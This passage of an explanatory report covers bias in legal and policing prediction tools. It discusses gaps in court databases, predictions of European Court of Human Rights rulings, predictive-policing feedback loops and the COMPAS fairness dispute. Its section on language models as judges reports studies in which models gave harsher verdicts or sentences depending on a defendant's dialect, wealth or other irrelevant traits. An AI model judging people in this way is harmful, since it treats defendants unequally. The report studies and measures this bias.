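These gaps matter more because they are not random. McAlister (2023) found that free court websites lack thousands of decisions a year from appeals by people without lawyers, and that these decisions never reach usable commercial databases either. Research cited by Kagan and colleagues suggests that judges are more likely to publish an asylum decision when the applicant wins, although a study of labour cases found no link between publication and which side won.

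Suppose a court hears 1,000 asylum appeals and grants 100 of them. If it publishes half of the grants and a tenth of the refusals, the database will contain 50 grants and 90 refusals. A classifier trained on it will overestimate applicants' chances, because they succeed in 36% of the published cases but only 10% of all appeals.

English records have gaps too. *How Public is Public Law* searched the main free website for 5,408 Administrative Court judgments from 2015 to 2020. The Law Gazette reported that only 55% were there, and that the biggest gap seemed to be in rulings that judges gave aloud on the spot. A newer official database lacked about 20% of the expected judgments in its first year, but only 3% of those from the Court of Appeal's civil division.

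China's courts have put more than 166 million judgments online since 2014, which makes their website an obvious source of training data. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, describe a way to estimate how many are missing. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order. If it has published $k$ judgments and the highest case number among them is $m$, a standard estimate of its total caseload is

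$$\hat{N} = m + \frac{m}{k} - 1$$

If 40 judgments are published and the highest case number among them is 160, the estimated total is 163 cases, so about a quarter are public. Statisticians used the same method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. The estimates had a median error of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases when compared with 110 known totals from Chinese courts.

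By this method, courts published about 68% of criminal cases between 2013 and 2018, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases. Coverage was often much lower in Xinjiang and Tibet than in coastal provinces. Privacy explains some of the gaps, particularly in family disputes, but some courts also seem to protect favoured parties. *Authoritarian transparency* (Liu, Wong and colleagues, 2022) compared the website with lawsuits that listed companies had to disclose. Courts had left out more than 60% of their opinions in these cases. They were more likely to withhold an opinion when the company was state-owned or being sued in its home court.

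Published judgments can also disappear. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts*, Liebman, Stern and colleagues (2023) found that more than 600,000 criminal cases were removed from the website between 2020 and 2021, and the deletions looked somewhat haphazard. New uploads fell as well. According to a rough count in the South China Morning Post, 76% of criminal judgments for 2018 were online, compared with 8% for 2022. Uploads have partly recovered since 2024. Developers who downloaded the same year's cases at different times may still have quite different training data.

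### Nine ways to treat an unappealed ruling

A published ruling might have changed if someone had appealed. The European Court of Human Rights decides most cases in a Chamber of seven judges, and a few go to a Grand Chamber of 17, whose rulings are final. In a 2025 paper, Steging and Zbiegień tried to predict the Grand Chamber's rulings on the right to a fair trial. They had 191 Grand Chamber cases and 5,902 Chamber cases, but nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have decided the Chamber cases.

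Before 2015, the Court found a violation in 87% of the Chamber cases and 63% of the Grand Chamber cases, so the developer cannot safely treat either set as a random sample of the other.

Steging and Zbiegień trained a language model designed for long documents to read the facts of each case and predict whether the Court had found a violation. They used cases from before 2015 for training and later ones for testing. They tried nine ways of handling the Chamber rulings, each on seven training samples with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The table gives the average scores, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect:

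| Treatment of Chamber rulings | 34 Grand Chamber test cases | 871 Chamber test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ruling as the label | −4.7 | 14.4 |
| Leave Chamber cases out | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| Leave them out, and give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 23.1 | 1.2 |
| Copy the result of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | −5.9 | 16.2 |
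| Use the share of judges who voted for a violation | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| Count a violation if any judge voted for one | 1.4 | 11.6 |
| Count no violation if any judge voted against one | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| Keep only unanimous rulings | 1.3 | 15.2 |

The scores in the first column seem better when the Chamber cases are left out, but 34 test cases are too few to establish this. A single case changes the share of correct predictions by about 3 percentage points. For a model that guesses, the standard deviation of the score is roughly $100/\sqrt{34}$, or 17 points, so guessing could easily produce any score from −34 to 34. All nine results fall within that range. Averaging over seven training samples does not make up for the small test set, because every model was tested on the same 34 cases. The scores also varied a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of 20 points when the Chamber cases were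 left out.

The scores on the 871 Chamber cases are more reliable, since guessing would usually score within 7 points of zero. Models that learned from Chamber cases scored between 9 and 16, while models trained only on Grand Chamber cases did no better than chance. But the labels in this test are Chamber rulings, so a high score shows that a model can imitate Chambers, which is a different task from predicting the Grand Chamber. The Grand Chamber models also had just 116 cases in each training sample. Most of the other models had more than ten times as many, which could explain much of the difference in scores.

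How researchers treat split rulings can greatly change the prediction for an individual case. In one case, the average prediction was 0.02 when the researchers kept only unanimous rulings and 0.93 when they counted any judge's vote for a violation. Another case showed an equally large difference, and the researchers found no clear reason for either. These two cases may not be typical, because the researchers used them to illustrate the problem.

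The Court writes its account of the facts after it has ruled, so the judges' view of a case may affect which facts they include and how they describe them. A classifier that takes this account as input can pick up clues from the wording that would not be available before the hearing. If a prejudiced court tends to describe one group's testimony as vague, its prejudice is in the input as well as the label.

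### Language models as judges

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, then tune it, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. The training text may include court rulings, but it also includes many other kinds of writing, so past rulings are only one possible source of bias.

In an influential early test, published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models up to GPT-4 a short text by an imaginary defendant, in either African American English or standard American English, with no evidence about the crime. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and, in a separate murder scenario, more likely to choose the death penalty for them. Tuning on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive but had not removed the prejudice against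 the dialect. The results show that a model can appear fair when a test names the defendant's race but unfair when the test only hints at it. They don't show how often current models show this prejudice, because AI companies have since replaced the models tested.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran a much larger test with Chinese criminal law. They started with 1,100 real judgments and a list of 65 characteristics that should not affect sentencing, including the defendant's gender, the judge's age and the level of the court. For each characteristic, they changed or added a statement about it and kept the other facts the same. They left out cases where the characteristic could legitimately matter, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They told each model to act as a judge and give a sentence.

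The 16 models tested included Chinese and American ones. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. With the randomness setting at zero, changing a characteristic changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. Some of these changes may be noise, because language models can give different answers to identical questions even at that setting.

To look for consistent differences, the researchers fitted a model of this form for each characteristic:

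$$\ln(\text{sentence in months} + 1) = \gamma + \alpha \times \text{characteristic} + \text{case} + \text{error}$$

The "case" term accounts for everything that stays the same between versions of a judgment. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 for women, for example, would mean sentences about 5% longer for women than for men when the facts are identical.

The researchers examined 96 such differences for each model. At a 10% significance threshold, about ten would look significant by chance, so the researchers checked whether each model had more than chance could plausibly explain. At the zero setting, 14 of 15 models did. This is strong evidence of bias somewhere in these models' sentencing, but the number of significant differences does not show how large they are.

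The defendant's wealth made a significant difference in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age did so in only one. Larger and newer models were not noticeably fairer. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were also more biased. This would be expected if they had learned from biased sentencing, but a correlation across so few models cannot prove it. None of the models was close to usable, because their sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

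*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that bias depends heavily on the situation. The study collected 19,800 answers from 11 leading models about emergency calls, varying people's gender, race and religious appearance, in English and Mandarin. Bias appeared when the call left the seriousness of the incident unclear and mostly disappeared when the priority was obvious. Religious appearance had the largest effect, and in several scenarios the differences went against the usual stereotypes. The study did not cover court decisions, but if models behave similarly there, a test made up of easy cases could miss most of the bias.

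*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models judge victims to be more virtuous because they are victims, and whether a person's prestige affects the models' judgement. The models were modestly less biased than people in some respects, but they idealised victims more. Results varied considerably between models and between repeated runs, which the paper cites as a reason not to use the models in court yet.

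### Where the bias came from

Changing one fact and keeping everything else the same can show that a model reacts to that fact, but not where it learned to do so. Hu and colleagues found that the models' biases tended to match those that researchers have found in real courts. Where gender made a difference, women generally received lighter sentences, and where household registration did, people registered in rural areas tended to receive harsher ones. The models could have learned these biases from judgments, but also from news reports or online discussions that express the same attitudes. Court records are unlikely to be the only source, because sexual orientation could also affect the sentences, and Chinese judgments rarely mention it.

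Hofmann and colleagues showed that tuning can also change how a model behaves. The prompt can too. Hu and colleagues told the models to ignore their identity as AI, and a different instruction might have produced different sentences. The police dispatch study found that the language of the test also mattered.

To measure the effect of judgments, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them. Suppose the developer does this and tests both versions before and after the same tuning. The gap between men's and women's sentences is:

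| | Trained without judgments | Trained with judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2 months | 6 months |
| After tuning | 1 month | 3 months |

The judgments add 4 months to the gap before tuning and 2 months to the gap after tuning. Someone who could test only the finished model would see a gap of 3 months but could not tell how much of it came from the judgments.

Steging and Zbiegień could compare training data in this way because they trained their own models. Outsiders cannot remove judgments from a commercial model's training data, but they can repeat a test with different prompts and, if the developer has released both versions, test the model before and after tuning. If the gap appears only after tuning, the tuning is probably responsible. If the gap is there before tuning and persists across many prompts, the original training text is the more likely source, though these tests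 cannot show whether the model learned the bias from judgments or from other text.

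## Retraining on records the tool helped to create

Once an agency starts using a tool, the tool's recommendations affect which cases the agency records next. Developers who retrain the tool on those records are partly training it on the results of its own predictions. Researchers call this a feedback loop.

Police deployment is the clearest example. Software predicts where crime will happen, officers patrol there, and what they find goes into the data for the next prediction. One of the best-known products is PredPol, which Los Angeles used until 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. It divides a city into small boxes and predicts a crime rate for each. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for box $n$ at time $t$, which comes from a model of earthquake aftershocks:

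$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the box's long-run crime rate. Each earlier incident, at time $t_i$, adds an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The formula does not account for how often police were in the box, so an incident that an officer noticed only because the software sent him there raises the prediction as much as one that a victim phoned in.

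### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used this formula for drug crime. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas.

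The researchers then ran the formula on the police records for each day of 2011. Patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The formula was only repeating a pattern already in the records, so this result does not involve feedback.

To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added these extra crimes to the data for later days. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted areas and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

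The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and the company has said that it does not use drug offences or arrests. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the human rights group where Lum and Isaac did the work, says that the feedback result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. That is true, but the result depends on the 20%, an assumption about how officers behave.

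### Two districts with equal crime

Ensign and colleagues used a simpler model to show why the loop occurs. Suppose the invented county has two police districts, East and West, with the same amount of crime. Police patrolled East more in the past, so the files contain 60 incidents from East and 40 from West. The county has one patrol car and must decide each morning where to send it.

The model treats this decision as drawing a ball from an urn with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. A red ball sends the car to East and a black ball sends it to West. If the officers find a crime, they put the ball back with another of the same colour. They are equally likely to find one in either district, so East's expected share after the next find is

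$$0.6 \times \frac{61}{101} + 0.4 \times \frac{60}{101} = 0.6$$

On average, East's share of the patrols stays at 60% however much data is collected, because 60% of the patrols produce 60% of the finds.

In any single run, East's share of patrols fluctuates before settling at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, whose parameters are the two starting counts. If East starts with 60 records and West with 40, East will usually end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols. If they start with only 6 and 4, the final share varies much more, and West ends up with most of the patrols about a quarter of the time.

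PredPol picks the boxes with the highest predictions, which is a different rule from sharing patrols out in proportion. If the county always sends its car to the district with more records, the car goes to East every day and West's count never rises above 40:

| Where the car goes | Now | After 100 more records | After 900 more records |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to records | 60% | 60% on average | 60% on average |
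| Always to the district with more records | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| In proportion, with the correction below | 60% | 55% on average | 51% on average |

*East's share of the records. The true share of crime is 50%.*

Even when patrols are assigned in proportion to the crimes officers find, a slight difference in crime rates can give one area a growing share of patrols. Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to East and 11% of visits to West, and start by visiting both equally. West produces 52.4% of the finds, which is its correct share. But if it then gets 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of the next finds, because the same difference in crime rates has counted twice. Ensign and colleagues prove that West eventually gets every patrol.

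If each district starts with 50 records, West typically needs about 7,000 records to reach a 60% share and more than a trillion to reach 90%. The share can shift much faster when a tool discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most drug records, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share moved towards 100% within 1,000 days.

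Their correction counts a find for less the likelier a patrol was to be there. Suppose officers make 60 finds in East and 40 in West. The county keeps each East record with a probability of 40%, the chance that the car would have gone to West, and each West record with a probability of 60%. That leaves 24 from each district. Dividing the finds by the chance of a patrol has the same effect without throwing any away:

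$$\frac{60}{0.6} = \frac{40}{0.4} = 100$$

This is the same weighting developers use for released defendants, and it has similar limits. The county must know how likely each district was to be patrolled, and every district must have had some chance of a patrol. The county also has to separate crimes officers found from crimes residents reported, since only the crimes officers found need correcting. The method also assumes that officers are equally thorough everywhere. If they stop twice as many people per visit in East, the corrected records can still make East look worse.

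### Crimes that victims report

Victims can call the police from anywhere, so their reports weaken the feedback loop. If reports are accurate and get the same weight as crimes officers discover, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, only 3 percentage points too many. But when they added reports to PredPol's data, the tool still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

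Like arrest records, though, reports may not be accurate. A district with more burglaries than another can have fewer on file if its residents report a smaller share of them, and the safer district will then get more patrols.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this in a simulation based on Bogotá, where a survey asks roughly 10,000 residents which crimes they have suffered and which they reported. The researchers generated crimes to match the survey, removed the unreported ones, and fitted a model like PredPol's to the rest. Predicted hotspots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where people reported more, including some with only medium crime. The researchers generated the crimes with the same type of model that they fitted, so they could attribute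 the error to reporting rather than to the choice of model. The simulation did not include patrols, so the bias it shows does not depend on a feedback loop.

It is hard to guess which American neighbourhoods would be disadvantaged. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which poor neighbourhoods did not consistently report crime less than others.

Policing can also change how much people report, so reports are not completely outside the feedback loop. *Human in the Loop*, Isaac's doctoral dissertation (2018), cites a study in which cities with 10% more officers per resident had a reporting rate for household thefts about 1.5% higher. Another study estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

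### The Baltimore simulation

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with older hotspot maps, which show where crime has recently been densest. They simulated 300 days of patrols using Baltimore's crime records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, and the crimes officers detected went into the next day's data.

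The team tried eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether the data also included victims' reports. The table shows how many of the eight had a growing gap:

| Gap | PredPol | Map of the past month | Map of a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods in general | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
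| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

PredPol concentrated patrols in fewer places in every scenario, but the racial gap in police share grew in only half of them. Where the gap shrank, patrols had started out favouring one group's neighbourhoods and were drifting towards the other's. Patrols mostly drifted towards white neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of all crimes, but drifted towards Black ones when it used records of aggravated assaults alone. Semsar and colleagues warn that a shrinking gap might reach zero and then grow in the other direction, and that 300 days may be too short to show this.

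On average, PredPol was fairer and more accurate than the older maps, although its bias generally grew faster. Going back to the maps would therefore not end the feedback loop.

The simulation treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened, and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. The drift towards white neighbourhoods is therefore measured relative to police records, which may be biased. The simulation also assumes that patrols prevent no crime.

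### Evidence from real patrols

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports the best-known field test. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and an algorithm each chose 20 boxes to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

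The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of arrests of Black, Latino and white people on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

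This is good evidence against a large, immediate change in whom the police arrested across a division. It is weaker evidence about the boxes, where there were few arrests. In Southwest's boxes, the Black share rose from 70% of 102 arrests to 76% of 208, but chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points in either direction. The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it could not show whether both sent officers to the wrong places. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

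The design was particularly unsuited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days took place in the same divisions, so by the next morning the analyst also had any records that patrols had added on an algorithm day. A loop would have affected both maps and mostly cancelled out in the comparison. To detect one, researchers would need to assign whole divisions to one method for a long period. The algorithm also did not use arrests as an input, and Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted about tools that do.

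Isaac reanalysed the arrests inside the boxes as rates per resident, and found a significant increase for Black people but not for Latino or white people. But his test is meant for counts, and converting small counts to rates per 100,000 can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. In the Foothill division, arrests of Black people rose from 2 to 9. He also objected, more convincingly, that the study combined arrests for every kind of crime, although the algorithm predicted only three.

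Some patrols produce hardly any new records. Akpinar and colleagues report that in a Pittsburgh trial, officers made four arrests in 20,000 hotspot patrols, while serious violence fell by 24% in long-term hotspots and 34% in temporary ones. If patrols prevent crime, fewer victims call from the places where officers go, so the tool predicts less crime there and patrols move elsewhere. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a balancing loop, as opposed to the reinforcing loop in Oakland.

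Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs of both in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the crimes it predicted, which changed the boxes it marked for patrol. The software kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. Serious crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, while recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise. Racial disparities in arrests grew for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. Whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself therefore depends partly on which crimes go into the data, and a tool trained on traffic incidents is more likely to reinforce its own predictions than one trained on burglaries.

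### The same loop in bail

In bail, the loop arises because a court can't observe whether the people it detains would have missed court. Retraining can therefore correct scores that are too low, but not scores that are wrongly high enough to cause detention. Suppose a court detains everyone with a score above 40% and retrains its tool each year on the people it released. Everyone's true risk of missing court is 25%, but the tool starts by scoring people from the north of the county at 45% and people from the south at 10%. A year later, 25% of the released southerners have missed court, so their score rises to the correct level. The court detained all the northerners, so it has no new outcomes for them and their score stays at 45%.

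Fraud investigation has the opposite problem. The agency checks people with high scores and can learn that it was wrong about them, but it learns nothing about people whose scores are too low.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study this mathematically in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). A prediction is "performative" if using it changes the population it is about. Earlier work showed that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, which is the best fit for the population it produces. That result assumes the developer sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if the developer retrains only on accepted people, the model can end up arbitrarily far from the stable one.

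Their example translates easily to bail. Suppose every defendant would return to court, and 90% of them have a prior arrest. The model has a single weight $\theta$, between 0 and 3:

$$P(\text{returns}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}$$

where $x$ is 1 for people without a prior arrest and −1 for people with one. The court releases anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. If $\theta$ starts anywhere above 0, the court releases only people without prior arrests. They all return, so retraining raises $\theta$ to 3. The model now gives them a 95% chance of returning and gives everyone else a 5% chance, although everyone else would return too. With all the outcomes, retraining would have set $\theta$ to 0 and given everybody 50%.

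A real model would have more than one weight, but the example shows that the loop can occur even if the tool changes nobody's behaviour. The researchers propose assuming a range for each rejected person's chance of success and training the model against the worst case within it. This keeps each retraining step within a known distance of the step the developer would take with complete data. The limit is tighter when the court releases more people or can justify narrower ranges. In lending simulations, the method came close to training on complete outcomes, but we can't expect the same in bail without a good basis for the ranges.

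### Monitoring for a loop

An agency can check for a feedback loop by recording how often it looked as well as what it found. In the two-district example, East had 60 incidents from 60 patrols and the other district had 40 from 40. The rates are the same, so East's larger total comes from its extra patrols. The agency should also record whether an officer or a resident reported each incident. If officers' reports rise in the targeted areas while residents' reports do not, the patrols are a likely cause of the increase.

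Sending a small share of patrols to random places would provide a comparison that the tool did not choose, as Rotterdam's random welfare checks did. A court cannot release people at random if they may be dangerous, but it can study those whom judges release despite high scores. Judges may have had good reasons for choosing those people, however. Having no outcomes for some type of defendant over many years is itself a warning sign.

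The agency needs to keep taking these measurements, because in Baltimore the gap on the first day was often a poor predictor of where patrols would end up. It should also track the concentration of patrols separately from racial gaps, since one can grow while the other shrinks.

Residents' crime reports need a separate check. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An agency can use an unusual pattern to decide where to investigate, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

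Developers can do some of this work before anyone uses the tool. She and her colleagues simulate a system many times under different assumptions, then rank the design choices and outside conditions by how much each affects long-term fairness. For a police tool, the assumptions could include how many extra crimes officers record in a targeted area and how many they prevent. If the simulated gap depends mostly on the extra recorded crimes, the police should measure these from the day they start using the tool.

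## Testing a tool for bias inherited from its data

A court that buys a finished tool often cannot find out how the developer chose the sample and the label or handled missing outcomes, but it can still test the scores. The usual way is to wait until outcomes are recorded and compare them with the predictions, separately for each group.

### Calibration and error rates

Let $Y$ be 1 for someone with the recorded outcome, such as a new arrest, and 0 for someone without it. Let $S$ be the person's score. A tool is calibrated if, at every score $s$,

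$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, \text{group A}) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, \text{group B})$$

If the score is a probability, both sides should also equal $s$. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so researchers check only whether people with the same score, such as 7, are rearrested at the same rate in each group.

Error rates require a threshold. Once a court has one, everybody falls into one of four categories:

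| | Had the outcome | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | True positive ($TP$) | False positive ($FP$) |
| Marked low risk | False negative ($FN$) | True negative ($TN$) |

Auditors then calculate three rates:

$$\text{false positive rate (FPR)} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false negative rate (FNR)} = \frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

$$\text{positive predictive value (PPV)} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

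The false positive rate covers only people without the outcome, the false negative rate only people with it, and the positive predictive value only people marked as high risk. Because each measure covers a different set of people, a tool can look fair by one and unfair by another.

### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's article on COMPAS, begins with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Prater was in prison for another theft and Borden had no new charges.

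Any imperfect tool will produce some pairs like this, so the statistics matter more. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted scores of 5 or more as high risk and looked for new arrests within two years. These are the results for Black and white defendants:

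| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants low risk much more often than Black defendants.

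Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, now trades as Equivant. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company pointed to the last row, where a high-risk label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. It also found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race. Outside researchers who defended the tool reported that it was calibrated.

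ProPublica also found that, after adjusting for age, gender, criminal history and new arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap could reflect answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, most of which the adjustment left out.

### Why a tool cannot pass every test

Both sides calculated correctly from the same table, and a simple example shows how their results can both be true. Suppose everyone in two towns, Ashby and Colby, has either a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and a tool scores everyone correctly. The court labels the people with a 60% chance as high risk.

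| | Ashby | Colby |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

Ashby has three times Colby's false positive rate, although the tool has not overstated anyone's risk. The COMPAS figures have the same pattern, so the gap in error rates neither proves nor rules out that the tool scored Black defendants too harshly.

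Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that some such gap is unavoidable. In a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, there are $FPR \times (1-p)N$ false positives and $(1-FNR) \times pN$ true positives. The ratio of false positives to true positives is also $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Putting these together gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

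If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the tool produces no false positives. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

The formula also shows the effect of removing one of the gaps. Chouldechova calculates that if a developer lowered the Black false positive rate to the white rate while holding the PPV at 59% for both groups, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%.

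Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated probabilities, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

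A short argument shows why. Let $x$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $y$ the average score of people without it. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate:

$$px + (1-p)y = p \quad \text{so} \quad (1-p)y = p(1-x)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for two different values of $p$ only when $x=1$ and $y=0$. The tool would then give a score of 100% to everyone with the outcome and 0% to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

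When the base rates are equal, a tool can pass a fairness test by giving everyone the average score. A court in the invented county could score all 2,000 people at 30% and satisfy every condition, but it would learn nothing about who is dangerous. Passing a fairness test therefore doesn't show that a tool is useful.

The proofs do not settle which measure a court should care about. Calibration matters to a judge who needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant. Error rates matter to the people who bear the mistakes. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people marked high risk a longer penalty than people marked low risk. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the races is

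$$(\text{longer penalty} - \text{shorter penalty}) \times (FPR_{\text{Black}} - FPR_{\text{white}})$$

If a high-risk label meant 60 days in jail and a low-risk label meant none, ProPublica's figures would imply an average of 27 days in jail for Black defendants who were not arrested again and 14 days for white defendants who were not. This 13-day difference would remain even if the scores were calibrated.

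### What recorded outcomes cannot reveal

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute compared scores with arrests. Measured against arrests, the invented county's scores of 18% for group A and 12% for group B pass a calibration test, even though 30% of each group reoffends.

Error rates can't distinguish biased recording from a real difference in reoffending either, though they may look more suspicious. With the earlier threshold of 15%, the false positive rate is 100% in A and 0% in B. A county where the police recorded offences equally and B really reoffended less would produce the same error rates, as well as the same arrest totals.

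Even a tool that passed every test could be badly biased. Suppose a tool flagged exactly the people who were recorded as rearrested, 180 in A and 120 in B. Measured against those records, it would be calibrated and have no false positives or false negatives in either group. But it would miss 40% of the people who actually reoffended in A and 60% of those in B.

Chouldechova warns that this could affect her own analysis. She cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Some people in the Broward data had probably reoffended without being arrested again. If the police catch one group more often than another, the measured error rates could be misleading.

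### Mistakes in the audit's own data

Auditors can also choose their cases badly. To find out who was arrested again within two years, ProPublica needed two years of records for everyone. Its records ended on 1 April 2016, so it should have left out anyone scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had left these people out only if they had no new arrest.

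Suppose COMPAS scored 100 people in October 2014 and 30 of them had a new arrest by April 2016. ProPublica's method would keep the 30 and drop the other 70, making the rearrest rate for people scored that month 100%. ProPublica's actual file included 998 people who should have been left out. Removing them lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
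|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates stay the same because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. The false negative rates hardly change either, because the extra people had scores similar to those of other people with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

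The correction has a larger effect on Northpointe's preferred measure, positive predictive value. The gap grows from about 4 points to 6, with Black defendants still more likely to be arrested again after a high score. Northpointe and other critics of ProPublica had analysed the same file without noticing the mistake. A tool trained on that file would overstate the average risk by about a quarter.

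ProPublica also checked its matching of names and dates of birth in a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%. Even with an error rate this low, an auditor would want to know whether the errors were more common in one group.

The Broward file has since become a standard dataset for testing new fairness methods. In 2021, Bao and colleagues objected to this use. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises their concerns: rearrest is a poor measure of reoffending, there is no reliable record of actual reoffending to correct it with, the inputs are racially biased, and even the race labels may be wrong. The sheriff's office recorded those labels. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this research, reports advice against using the COMPAS data to demonstrate new methods, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate about criminal justice.

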